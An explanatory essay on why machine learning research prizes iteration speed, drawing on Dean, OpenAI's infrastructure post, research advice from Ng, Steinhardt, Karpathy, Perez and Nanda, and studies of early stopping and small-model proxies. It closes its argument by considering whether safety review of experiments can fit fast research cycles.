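# Iteration speed as a core value in machine learning research, and whether safety review can fit it

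## What is iteration speed, and why does machine learning research prize it?

Iteration speed is how quickly a researcher can turn an idea into a test, read the result and choose the next idea. It matters in most experimental sciences, but in machine learning, where programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, it has become something closer to a professional value. Guides teach newcomers to prize it, laboratories build software to increase it, and researchers tend to treat whatever reduces it as a defect. Safety review of experiments usually reduces it at least a little, so anyone who wants such review inside an AI laboratory has to take into account people's reasons for caring so much about speed, many of which are good.

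### Training runs, compute and the iteration cycle

A machine learning model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label or half a sentence into a guess at the next word. A computer sets these numbers through a procedure that Jeff Dean, then head of the Google Brain research team, summarized in three steps in his talk *Large-Scale Deep Learning for Intelligent Computer Systems*. The computer picks a random training example, which consists of an input and the right answer. It runs the model on the input, then adjusts the parameters to bring the output closer to the right answer. It repeats these steps a great many times, and one execution of the whole process is called a training run.

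This repetition takes compute, meaning processor time. Much of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of model behind most recent progress. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) recalls writing an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training a neural network with 64 processors instead of one, believing this would let networks solve more interesting problems. The field turned out to need about a million times more computing power than it had in 1990. Dean also cites a 2008 comparison in which a GPU ran some learning methods up to 72.6 times as fast as the best version for an ordinary processor, enough to cut a ten-week run to about a day.

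One training run is rarely enough to answer a research question, so the researcher looks at the result, changes something and tries again. An iteration cycle is one pass from an idea, through code and a run, to a result that shapes the next idea. Cycle time is the total time this takes, including coding, queueing, running and analysis.

Guerquin (2022), in *Introducing Ai2's Beaker*, described a typical experiment at Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute whose researchers use an in-house system called Beaker. A researcher writing code to train a model requests a session on a machine with a GPU, gets one within seconds, and tests the code there on a small sample of data. When the code works, Beaker packages the program, and the researcher submits it with a short specification of the data and hardware it needs. The system finds a free GPU, runs the program unattended and saves the trained model. The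 researcher can watch the log during the run and later compare the results with earlier experiments on a website. In one year Ai2 ran over 100,000 experiments this way, for over 300,000 hours of work, or roughly three hours each. Guerquin summarized the benefit as "we can move fast and learn things".

Waiting in the queue for GPUs can be the longest part of an iteration. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a monitoring study of one GPU cluster, found that the median request for a single GPU waited nearly two hours and the median request for several GPUs waited two days. Most people on that cluster asked for one GPU, as one would expect if the queue influenced which experiments they attempted. Yet over a ten-day sample, the cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity. Small jobs don't always get through faster. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*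 (2024) found that evaluation jobs, which test a model and need few GPUs, waited longest because researchers submit them in large batches at low priority.

Running the experiment is often quick by comparison. *SAKURAONE* (2026) found that most jobs on a cluster serving a single language-model project finished within tens of minutes. Most jobs were also small, but a minority of large ones used most of the GPU time.

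The way a cycle's time is split determines which improvements help most. Suppose a cycle takes four hours, with an hour of coding, two hours in the queue, half an hour of running and half an hour of analysis, which allows two cycles in a working day. A chip twice as fast would save fifteen minutes per cycle, while eliminating the queue would save two hours and double the number of cycles per day. A laboratory that wants speed will therefore try to reduce waiting time as well as computing time, and administrative delays lengthen the cycle just as technical ones do.

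### How waiting changes the research

Researchers soon adapt to slow results by working differently, whereas the arithmetic above assumes that they sit and wait. Dean graded these adaptations in a slide from his talk, "Turnaround Time and Effect on Research".

| Time to a result | Dean's comments |
|---|---|
| Minutes, hours | "Interactive research! Instant gratification!" |
| 1–4 days | "Tolerable": researchers make up for the lost back-and-forth by starting many runs side by side |
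| 1–4 weeks | "High value experiments only", and the research grinds to a halt |
| More than 1 month | "Don't even try" |

When an experiment finishes within an hour, researchers can use each result to choose the next experiment. When it takes three days, they have to guess in advance which variants will matter and start them all together, which uses more compute and makes less use of what they learn from each run. When it takes several weeks, someone has to decide which experiments are worth running at all. In the recorded talk *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*, Dean said that science has "a very different qualitative feel" when an experiment takes minutes or hours than when it takes a month.

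Dean's scale is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and he offered no measurements to support it. He presented it alongside TensorFlow, Google's software for building and training models, which he was promoting partly on its speed. He used the scale again in 2017, in *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow*, under the heading "Experiment Turnaround Time and Research Productivity". In the earlier talk, he followed the scale with a promise to train in a day what would take a single GPU six weeks. That speedup moves an experiment from "Don't even try" to "Tolerable" without changing the idea behind it, so two researchers with the same idea but different hardware may do quite different kinds of research.

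### One idea at OpenAI, from small images to large ones

*Infrastructure for deep learning* (2016), an OpenAI post by Vicki Cheung, Jonas Schneider, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, describes how experiments slow down as a project grows. OpenAI's researchers began by testing an idea on a small problem, where they wanted to run many improvised experiments quickly. They would log in to a machine, start a script, and ideally have a result in under an hour. If the idea showed promise, they tried it on larger datasets with more GPUs, in jobs that lasted several days. Cheung and her colleagues called the early stage "unstructured and rapid" and the later one "methodical and somewhat painful", and considered both necessary.

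Their example concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images by training two networks against each other. A generator makes pictures, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Training can go wrong when the generator "collapses" and makes the same realistic picture over and over. A discriminator that judges one picture at a time can't detect this, because each picture looks fine by itself. Tim Salimans had the idea of showing the discriminator a whole batch at once, so that it could detect the repetition and training would push the generator away from it.

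Salimans tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. For each test, he only had to train a small model and look at the pictures it produced. After a few quick rounds, he had about the best CIFAR-10 samples the group had seen. Ian Goodfellow then took the method to ImageNet, a far larger collection with a thousand classes in the version used for a well-known contest. He had to spread the model over several GPUs, each job pushed multiple machines to 90% of their capacity, and training still took many days. "Every experiment became precious", and he logged each result meticulously. The pictures were good, but not as good as the group had hoped. OpenAI's researchers tested many explanations for the shortfall and had not found the answer when the post appeared. The small experiments had correctly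 identified a promising idea but gave little indication of how well it would work at a larger scale.

OpenAI described another experiment that grew from one GPU to 60 and then to nearly 1,600 within a few weeks.

The same post shows that OpenAI cared about delays of even seconds. Its scheduling software, Kubernetes, required every job to come in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Containers had advantages, such as keeping a snapshot of the exact code behind each experiment. But building a new one "can add precious extra seconds to a researcher's iteration cycle", so OpenAI wrote a tool that copied code from a researcher's laptop straight into a ready-made container.

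The company made a similar choice about its network. Researchers like to watch a job while it runs, so their laptops need to connect to the machine running it. Under OpenAI's first design, they had to declare and set up a separate opening for each connection. In its post, OpenAI acknowledged in a parenthesis that this was "cleaner from a strict isolation perspective", but said it "added too much friction". OpenAI connected the cluster's internal network directly to the laptops instead. This was probably a sensible trade for a small laboratory that trained image generators, though it looks less obviously sensible now that OpenAI has, in 2026, put much stricter isolation around its research work. OpenAI seems to have needed little reason for the decision beyond the inconvenience to researchers.

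### Why the value took hold in this field

Chemists and drug developers would like faster experiments too, but speed is unusually rewarding in machine learning for a few reasons. The most important is probably the lack of good theory. The OpenAI post begins, "Deep learning is an empirical science". Salimans could not have calculated whether his change would cure the collapse, nor could Goodfellow have calculated how it would perform on ImageNet. Machine learning researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works, whereas structural engineers can rule out most bad bridge designs on paper.

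David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, admitted in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that he and many other mathematical scientists at first found it hard to accept how much of the field's work had no theorem behind it. Recht (2026) went further in *Benchmarking Culture*, describing machine learning as having "no foundation beyond evaluation", though he did not mean this as a complaint. If researchers can only find things out by running experiments, the number of experiments they can run limits how much they can learn.

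Experiments are also easy to repeat, because they run on a computer and take only a few commands to rerun. Small experiments are useful because they often help predict the results of large ones. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, designers of image models long used CIFAR-10 for everyday development and tested only promising candidates on ImageNet. Researchers later found that popular models rank in largely the same order on both datasets, although accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another. OpenAI's experience with GANs loosely fits this pattern, since the idea carried over to ImageNet but the results were worse.

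Most machine learning experiments end in a score on a benchmark, a shared test that ranks models, so a researcher knows at once whether a change helped. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) traces this habit to a period of weakness. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter that dismissed people working on speech recognition as "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers" and discouraged further funding. Over the next two decades the field responded by adopting common tasks and automatic scoring, which gave funders something to check. Researchers resented being ranked at first, but the linguist Mark Liberman, whom Campolo quotes, recalled that they were soon scoring themselves as often as they could. He called the repeated cycles of training and testing "addictive". Dean's "Instant gratification!" also describes fast results as a pleasure. Researchers are attached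 to fast results partly because they enjoy them, so efficiency doesn't fully explain the attachment.

Donoho's own explanation for the field's pace is what he calls frictionless reproducibility. It combines three practices:

- Researchers share their data.
- They share code that others can run again exactly as it was.
- They compete on "challenges", public tasks with a fixed measure of success and a leaderboard.

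Donoho argues for combining the three practices by showing what happens when one is missing. The million-dollar Netflix Prize had data and a score, but entrants did not generally share their code, so others could not build on it. Clinical researchers may share tasks and methods but keep patient records private, which leaves outsiders with no data to run the methods on. With data and code but no challenge, researchers have no agreed measure of improvement. When all three are present, a researcher can be running another team's experiment, or an altered version of it, within minutes or even seconds of hearing about it. Thousands of people can then quickly make small changes and build on each other's. Donoho credits this loop with the progress of the 2010s, and thinks methods other than deep learning could have played much the same role.

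That last claim is hard to test, because compute grew enormously over the same years, and Donoho acknowledges "a kernel of truth" in the view that scale drove the progress. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists the 16 commentaries that the journal printed with his article, including Lorena Barba's "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction".

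Later events fit poorly with the strong form of the argument, because models have kept improving quickly even though the leading companies now share much less. Recht remarks that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, came with a press release formatted like a paper, and *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks companies highlight serve market positioning more than scientific comparison. Perhaps the sharing now happens within companies, where colleagues can still get each other's code, data and scores. In that case the loop survives, but it includes fewer people and outsiders can't observe it.

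Donoho uses "friction" for obstacles as different as a missing link and a regulator's review, which makes both sound like waste. He praises access that is "immediate" and "permissionless", and one of his headings reads "Friction spoils everything". He counts paywalls and missing links as friction. In his account of the Covid-19 vaccines, the science was almost instantaneous, and the friction came from politics, regulation, manufacturing and public outreach. But he doesn't always treat friction as bad. In a footnote he observes, with apparent approval, that diplomats managed to "inject friction into the development of nuclear weapons" through test bans and other measures.

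### What a failed experiment costs

Whether friction is waste depends on what it prevents. Most of the reasoning above rests on the assumption that it prevents very little, because a failed experiment uses up only time and compute. When a GAN collapses and produces identical pictures, the researcher loses a few GPU hours but gains a clue about what went wrong. OpenAI's post describes failure as part of the method, since making a model work usually requires "seeing it fail in every conceivable way".

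When failure costs this little, it is often better to try first and think afterwards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a run takes one GPU half an hour, and that discussing whether to start it would take two colleagues just as long. The discussion will normally cost more than the run, even if nine such runs in ten come to nothing. For a great many experiments, asking permission therefore costs more than it could save.

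Researchers do become careful once runs get expensive. Goodfellow kept his meticulous log on ImageNet, and Dean reserved waits of several weeks for "High value experiments only". But this care protects the compute budget. A run that takes many days gets scrutiny because it is expensive, and a half-hour run gets none because it is cheap, though price is a poor guide to the harm a run could do. The distinction hardly mattered in 2016, since a network that draws poor pictures of dogs can't affect anyone outside the cluster. It matters much more when a model can write and execute code, or reach the internet, while researchers are still training and testing it, because the harm from a failure is then no longer limited by the price of the run, even if the run takes only half an hour on one GPU.

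## What does research advice tell people to do?

New machine learning researchers learn to value speed partly from supervisors and partly from a small set of essays, course slides and blog posts by experienced researchers about how they work. Nearly all of these experienced researchers recommend running short experiments and failing early. They disagree about how much care to take before a run and how much one can learn from a failed run.

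### Going round the loop

Andrew Ng, whose online courses have introduced many people to machine learning, states the advice to iterate quickly most plainly. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) expects a team to go through the iteration cycle many times, since the first few ideas usually fail, and writes, "The faster you can go round this loop, the faster you will make progress."

Ng devotes a lot of space to reading results. In his running example, a team building an app that finds pictures of cats has no fixed score, so it has to install each new version and play with the app for a few hours. The team would still miss an improvement from 95.0% to 95.1%, yet much of a system's progress comes from dozens of gains that small. Ng therefore tells new teams to take less than a week to choose a single score and a development set, a collection of examples on which they compare versions. They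 can correct both later, and may well need to, because after enough comparisons a model starts to fit the quirks of the set, and the most accurate version may turn out to let through pornographic pictures.

The book also recommends pausing to check whether an idea is worth the time before building it. In its example, a team member wants to spend a month on software that will stop the app from mistaking dogs for cats. Before agreeing, Ng would look through 100 pictures that the system got wrong and count the dogs. If there are five, the month's work can raise accuracy from 90% to 90.5% at best, and if there are fifty, it could reach 95%. The count takes less than two hours, but Ng has seen many engineers resist it because starting to build feels more exciting.

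In a footnote, Ng limits the advice to build a first system within days to people who make applications, rather than those who want to publish papers. More generally, Ng's letter *Iteration in AI Development* recommends experimenting instead of planning when there are several options with no obvious winner and experiments would quickly show how each performs. Both conditions concern what the team can learn. Ng doesn't include a condition about the harm an experiment might do, presumably because a system such as a cat detector does little harm when it works badly.

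François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, describes the same cycle as idea, experiment and analysis. *The loop of progress* (Chollet, 2022) extends it to debugging, product design and science. Chollet thinks that good ideas come from years of refinement, and that the people who win machine learning competitions are those who iterated most, whether or not they began with the cleverest approach. Since time is limited, he advises researchers to find and remove bottlenecks in the loop. He suggests Keras for writing the code quickly, so, like Dean, he had a product to promote.

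Chollet also wants researchers to learn more from each cycle, since he thinks progress depends on this as well as on the number of cycles. People tend to design experiments that will prove them right, and he thinks they learn almost nothing from these. Experiments that could prove them wrong are less pleasant but much more informative.

### Steinhardt's arithmetic of failure

In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes trying to get the most information from each hour. He reports that he had made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach and afterwards finished a project every four months on average, though he acknowledges that other changes contributed.

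For a project whose parts must all succeed, Steinhardt recommends ordering tasks by how informative they are per unit of time, which favours tasks that are quick and likely to fail. He used to do the easy parts first, but he would often hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan, including the easy work. Starting with the hardest part isn't quite right either, because a task can be hard merely by being long. A tricky calculation may take days, but someone who has done many like it will almost certainly finish, so it makes more sense to begin with a shorter, unfamiliar task that might show the plan won't work.

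He offers two ways to calculate this. The expected-time-saved method asks how much later work a failure would spare. The failure-rate method treats failure as something that can turn up at any moment, with the same chance in every minute of work. If λ is that rate, the chance of getting through a task of length T without failing is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to p, the chance of success, and solving for λ gives

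λ = −ln(p) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rate is zero for a task that is certain to succeed, and it rises as success becomes less likely or the task gets shorter. Researchers should do the tasks with the highest rates first.

Steinhardt tries both methods on an easy task and a hard one.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 40% |
| Duration | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
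| Expected time saved by doing it first | 10% of 240 = 24 minutes | 60% of 30 = 18 minutes |
| Failure rate | −ln(0.9) / 0.5 ≈ 0.21 per hour | −ln(0.4) / 4 ≈ 0.23 per hour |

By expected time saved, the easy task should come first. By failure rate, the hard one should, though only just.

The methods rank the tasks differently because they make different assumptions about when a researcher finds out that a task has failed. In the expected-time-saved method, this happens only at the end, so the hard task takes four hours even if it fails. In the failure-rate method, a task that fails usually does so partway through. The hard task fails so often that its average time drops from 240 minutes to about 157, while the easy task's drops only from 30 to about 28. The hard task moves to the front because it is now a much quicker test.

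In this example, choosing the better task order saves at most six minutes on average, while finding out about failures early saves well over an hour. If failures appear only at the end, the whole project takes an average of 246 minutes with the easy task first and 252 with the hard task first. If failures can appear at any time, the averages are about 170 and 169 minutes.

Steinhardt prefers the failure rate partly because it works for any number of tasks. The researcher calculates each task's rate and sorts the tasks by it. Sorting also works for the other method, at least when the tasks are independent, if the researcher divides each task's chance of failure by its duration and starts with the highest result. Steinhardt thought that method required comparing every possible order, and ten tasks have more than three million. He says that his numbers are invented and that nobody can estimate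 such chances precisely. In practice he sorts tasks into rough groups.

He thinks the larger gain comes from learning whether a task is feasible without completing it, which he calls "de-risking". Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before spending days on the rest. Someone building a system with one difficult component can first put in a version that cheats, for example by looking up the right answers. If the system performs badly even with the cheat, there is no point in building the real component.

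De-risking matters more when a project has many possible versions. If an approach has three steps and ten ways to do each, and the steps affect one another, there are a thousand combinations to try. A researcher who tries one combination and fails has learned perhaps a thousandth of what there is to know about the approach. Steinhardt therefore asks why each attempt failed, hoping to find a reason that rules out many combinations at once. He once spent months on several approaches before noticing that they were all failing for the same reason, although he'd had the data to see it within a couple of weeks.

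### Choosing the question and answering it fast

Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, teaches undergraduates a less mathematical version. His *Vectoring in Research* describes two skills that he thinks every successful professor at Stanford, where he teaches, needs. Vectoring is identifying a project's biggest current risk, and velocity is reducing that risk quickly. To vector, students list their untested hunches and risky decisions, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and work only on the top one, which they should be able to resolve in about a week. Then they rank the questions again, since the answer has usually raised new ones.

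Velocity in this sense differs from visible progress. *Velocity in Research*, Liu and Gillespie's later version of Bernstein's slides, describes a student who has tried many creative ideas, all of which failed. This student has made little progress but has shown high velocity, and the teacher will be "thrilled". The teacher will be disappointed by a student who spent the same time tunnelling into a single idea. Bernstein believes that nearly every project has a "swamp", a long stretch in which nothing works, and that good researchers stand out by how quickly they try different ways to escape.

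In Liu and Gillespie's machine learning example, a team has a model that handles images, text and audio, and wants to find out whether adding video would improve it. The team plans to download videos, extract two frames from each, feed the frames into the image part of the model, and retrain it. Two weeks later, the team is still downloading videos. Liu and Gillespie would instead start by changing the model to take two images at once, using blank frames in place of real ones. Next they would use frames from one real video, and only then collect the rest. Blank frames can't show whether video helps, but they can show within days whether the modified model trains at all. If it doesn't, the team has no use for the videos yet.

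This requires lower standards for everything except the question at hand. Students who feel slow usually can't work any harder, so Liu and Gillespie tell them to build something narrower and cruder. They recognise that the mess needs cleaning up eventually, and suggest doing it when people are too tired to think of new ideas.

Vectoring also has to account for the time and money needed to answer a question. Miranda (2026), who teaches the method at Stanford, gives the example of a 2023 paper written with Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo. Many researchers believed that language models suddenly acquired certain abilities once they grew large enough. The three suspected that the jumps came from how people measured the abilities. The scoring might be too strict, the tests too short, or the model sizes too few. Longer tests would have meant writing new questions, and more sizes would have meant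 training models at a million dollars or more each. Changing the scoring required neither, so they tried that first. If the jumps disappeared under less strict scoring, they would already have their main result.

Miranda concludes that researchers should sometimes work on the biggest risk they can tackle this week, which may not be the biggest risk overall. This compromise is sensible and close to Steinhardt's rule. However, a group that follows it may keep choosing questions it can answer quickly and never get to one that takes longer but on which the whole project depends. Miranda doesn't discuss this danger.

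### The case for going slower

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) for the company's fellows in 2017 and published it later. He worried more about researchers jumping between ideas than about slow experiments. He considers the choice of problem more important than technical skill. In his experience, researchers switch problems too soon more often than too late, because a promising idea can appear not to work until every detail is right. He recommends keeping a daily notebook and reviewing it every week or two, partly to notice a habit of leaving projects unfinished.

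Schulman's own career is an example. As a graduate student, he wanted a simulated humanoid to learn to run by trial and error. When DeepMind researchers got impressive results on Atari games with a different family of methods, many people rushed to improve on them. Schulman had already looked into those methods and found them unsuitable for running, so he carried on with his own work, which produced the algorithms he is now best known for. Liu and Gillespie also warn against changing projects after a bad week, since the next project will have hard stretches too.

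Andrej Karpathy, who was leading Tesla's AI work at the time, objected to haste more directly. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), he warns that a "fast and furious" approach to training "does not work and only leads to suffering". He explains that neural networks fail silently. Ordinary software often crashes when the programmer makes a mistake, but a badly configured network will usually train anyway and perform somewhat worse. For example, if a programmer adds mirror images of the training pictures but forgets to mirror their labels, the network may learn to recognise mirrored pictures and adjust its answers, and still perform well enough that nobody looking at the score would suspect a bug.

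Karpathy's recipe therefore starts with the data, before any neural network code. He spends hours looking through thousands of examples, and has found duplicates and corrupted labels this way. Next he builds the whole training and testing procedure around a model so simple that he is unlikely to have got it wrong, and tests the procedure. He trains the model on blank inputs, which should give worse results than real ones, and on as few as two examples, which it should be able to memorise perfectly. If it can't, there is a bug, and he finds it before going on. He then adds one complication at a time, predicting the effect of each before he checks it. He encourages readers to "try a large number of experiments" only at the end.

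This is a serious objection to counting runs, but it hardly applies to Steinhardt's advice, because Karpathy's tests are quick experiments that could reveal a fatal problem, and he does them first. He disagrees with people who assume that every completed run is informative. Forty runs through a broken procedure may teach a researcher nothing, or convince them of something false. Ng's position is similar. *Building Machine Learning Systems Is More Debugging Than Development*, another of his letters, recommends building a system quickly and then spending most of the time debugging it. Karpathy would do more of the checking before the system grows complicated.

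### Safety researchers give the same advice

Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, strongly favors speed, in contrast to Karpathy's caution. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) lists what he looks for in collaborators who run experiments on language models to study alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. He gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, including 45% for speed of implementation alone. Driving the direction of the project counts for 20%. He describes a very good collaborator as someone who reports whether an idea worked the day after discussing it, and who produces more results than a weekly one-hour meeting can cover.

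Perez cites Steinhardt and follows the same principle. To find out whether a model can do something, he first sends it 10 to 100 messages in an ordinary chat window. If that isn't enough, he adds worked examples to the prompt, or takes many answers and keeps the best. He trains the model on examples only after trying these methods, and uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, as a last resort because it is slow and complicated. He tries to keep frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that he can start one in the evening, read the result in the morning and have the next one ready by night. To fit this schedule, he will use a smaller model or cut a test to 1,000 questions, or even 300.

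He also praises people who spot a good project idea, try it "without asking", and come back with a working prototype. In context, he is encouraging junior researchers to take initiative by trying ideas without first getting a supervisor's opinion. He otherwise wants frequent updates from them. Still, a researcher who has learned to see asking first as a weakness will probably bring that attitude to other kinds of permission.

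A reader who commented on Perez's post doubted that Steinhardt's method suits this work, because abstract ideas in deep learning are hard, perhaps impossible, to falsify, and failing to get one to work teaches little that carries over to others. The reader preferred Bernstein's advice to try many distinct approaches until one leads to an insight that generalises. If this is right, Steinhardt's p is a poor guide, since it measures the chance that one attempt works, which is weak evidence about the idea behind it. Steinhardt asks for the cause of each failure for this reason, but finding the cause can be the hardest part. OpenAI's researchers tested many explanations for their disappointing ImageNet pictures without finding the right one. When causes are that hard to find, trying more things may be the best strategy, and the number of runs matters more than Steinhardt's model implies.

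Neel Nanda's *My Research Process* (2025) names moving fast as one of three mindsets for research, alongside seeking the truth and setting priorities. Nanda works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. He recommends "a deep-seated sense of impatience", prefers to start with quick and dirty experiments, and wants researchers to ask how they could find out as early as possible that a direction is doomed. He considers short feedback loops one of the great advantages of his field. But he also guesses that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough, and he warns that sloppiness can introduce bugs that waste more time than it saved.

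Nanda reconciles speed with rigor by saying when each matters most. His companion post, *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses, and writing up the result. Speed matters most in exploration, when the researcher doesn't yet know what to ask and a false belief does little harm if new evidence keeps arriving. Once there is a definite hypothesis, Nanda wants strong comparisons, searches for other explanations, and checks for bugs. He sets a still higher standard for anything that has to persuade other people.

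He later added a check on whether the work is worthwhile. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recommends starting from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as making models believe that they are not being tested. The researcher then finds a measurable task that stands in for that goal today and sees whether the research helps with it. A team with very quick feedback can still need this check, because it may be getting quick answers to an unimportant question.

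### More runs, faster learning and fewer obstacles

When researchers praise iteration speed, they may mean completing more runs, learning faster, or having fewer things in their way. These are easy to conflate because they usually go together. Perez wants all three, and a good tool can provide them at once. But one can improve without the others. Ng's two hours with the misclassified pictures speed up learning without a new run. A researcher whose code has the silent bugs Karpathy describes can complete any number of runs and learn nothing from them.

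Removing obstacles can also become a goal in itself. *Machine Learning Productivity Hacks*, a blog post by a machine learning engineer, describes small tools for fetching files from a remote machine, opening graphs in under ten seconds and raising an alert when a run crashes. The engineer guessed that some of them saved about 15 minutes a day, but cared more about the reduced friction and no longer dreaded checking on runs. This suggests that researchers will dislike an interruption more than the time it takes would justify.

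Safety review conflicts directly only with the wish for fewer obstacles, since a reviewer who can stop an experiment is an obstacle, however quick or helpful. Researchers can still do nearly as many runs if one approval covers a whole series. Review need not slow learning either, and could improve it, because a reviewer may ask what the researcher expects to happen and what else could explain the result. Karpathy and Nanda want researchers to ask these questions anyway. Bernstein, who teaches students to strip away everything inessential, also helped set up an ethics review for research proposals at Stanford, so he at least saw no contradiction between the two.

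Review can still slow learning indirectly by delaying results, and how much it does so depends heavily on when the review happens. A researcher on Perez's schedule might finish the code at 5 p.m. for a run that takes 16 hours (the times are invented). If a reviewer answers within ten minutes, the result is ready shortly after 9 the next morning, and the researcher loses almost nothing. If the reviewer answers at 9 the next morning, the run ends at 1 a.m. the following night, and the researcher reads the result a full day late. Reviewing the plan while the previous run was still going would cause no delay.

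## Do more and shorter experiments produce better research?

The advice to run many short experiments comes mostly from successful researchers describing how they work, who can be wrong about why they succeeded. The advice is sound only if short experiments predict the results of longer ones well enough to choose between ideas. Researchers also have to distinguish real improvements from lucky results, which gets harder as they try more things. The evidence on both points is now fairly good, and it supports keeping experiments small more strongly than running many of them.

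### Stopping weak runs early

Before training a model, a researcher has to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Nobody can calculate the best combination, so researchers try many. Training every candidate to the end would use most of the compute on settings that looked bad within minutes.

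Successive halving avoids much of this waste. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, borrowed the method from work on a related statistical problem and applied it to training runs. The researcher starts every candidate on a small budget and measures its loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions improve, on data held back from training. The worse half of the candidates stop there. The rest get more compute, and the researcher repeats the process until one remains. Every round uses an equal share of the total budget, so the allowance for each surviving candidate doubles. With 16 candidates and 64 GPU hours (invented numbers), it works like this:

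| Round | Candidates | Extra hours for each | Hours each has had so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

The winner gets 15 hours of training, compared with four for each candidate under an equal split. In their own experiments, Jamieson and Talwalkar typically matched the accuracy of standard methods in about a tenth of the time.

The method works only if early rankings hold, and Jamieson and Talwalkar worked out when they must. Suppose two runs would eventually settle at losses ν₁ and ν₂, with ν₁ the lower. Let γ(t) be the furthest that either run's loss can still be from its final value at time t or later. The ranking at time t is certain to be right if

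γ(t) < (ν₂ − ν₁) / 2

because neither loss can then be on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two final values. If one run will settle at 2.0 and the other at 2.2 (invented numbers again), it is safe to compare them once both are within 0.1 of where they will end up. Near-ties take longest to settle, but a wrong choice between them also costs least.

Nobody knows γ for a real neural network. A run's loss may approach its final value very slowly, so a researcher can never completely rule out that a discarded candidate would have been the best.

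Stopping experiments early can mislead researchers in practice as well as in theory. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen, David Hall, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang compared ten optimizers, the procedures used to update a model's parameters at each training step. They found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse as the learning rate fell towards the end of a run, so someone who stopped both runs halfway might have kept the wrong one. Early results are probably reliable for ruling out very bad candidates and much less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

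### Small models as a guide to large ones

Researchers also save compute by shrinking the model. A company choosing training text for a large language model can't afford to train a large model on every candidate collection. Instead, it usually trains a small model on each and chooses the collection that produces the best small model. For years there was little evidence on how often this method picks the right collection, because hardly anyone trained large models on the rejected ones.

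Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide*, using every combination of 25 text collections, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Then, for each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they checked whether the collection that produced higher-scoring small models also produced higher-scoring billion-parameter models.

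Comparisons between models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner at large scale about 80% of the time, while guessing would have been right half the time. Each small run used only about 2% of the compute of a large one, because larger models in this study also trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of model size. This is good evidence for testing ideas at small scale first.

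It also means that one choice in five was wrong. Some of those errors were probably between collections that were nearly tied, so they matter little. Others may come from crossovers, where one collection is better for small models and another is better for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross, though they found it hard to separate real crossovers from noise. In principle, researchers could predict a crossover by training models of several sizes and extending the trend. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one small size.

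How well small models predicted the better training text depended on the benchmark and how it was scored. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, tiny models could predict it with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, nothing smaller than the target model did much better than guessing. Two programming benchmarks seemed useless for prediction at first, because the small models got almost everything wrong whichever text they had learned from. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, the small models' predictions rose to about 80% correct. Miranda's team had changed the scoring in its own study for a similar reason. A better measurement can help more than a longer run, and it usually takes less compute.

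A billion parameters is very small compared with a frontier model, and the study covers only one ratio of training text to model size. It also concerns benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether small experiments predict the harms a large model might cause.

### What very cheap experiments have produced

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. A run takes minutes and everyone can copy the record-holder's code, so the contest has all three practices that Donoho credits for the field's pace. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

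METR judged how original each record was. Relatively shallow changes, such as adjusting a setting or switching to a newly released software library, and moderately difficult adaptations together accounted for roughly 21 of the 31-fold gain. Ideas that contributors imported directly from papers and libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted by 3.0, and ideas they invented by 1.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying existing ideas. Fast cycles ought to help most with this kind of work, because there are many candidates and each can be tested quickly.

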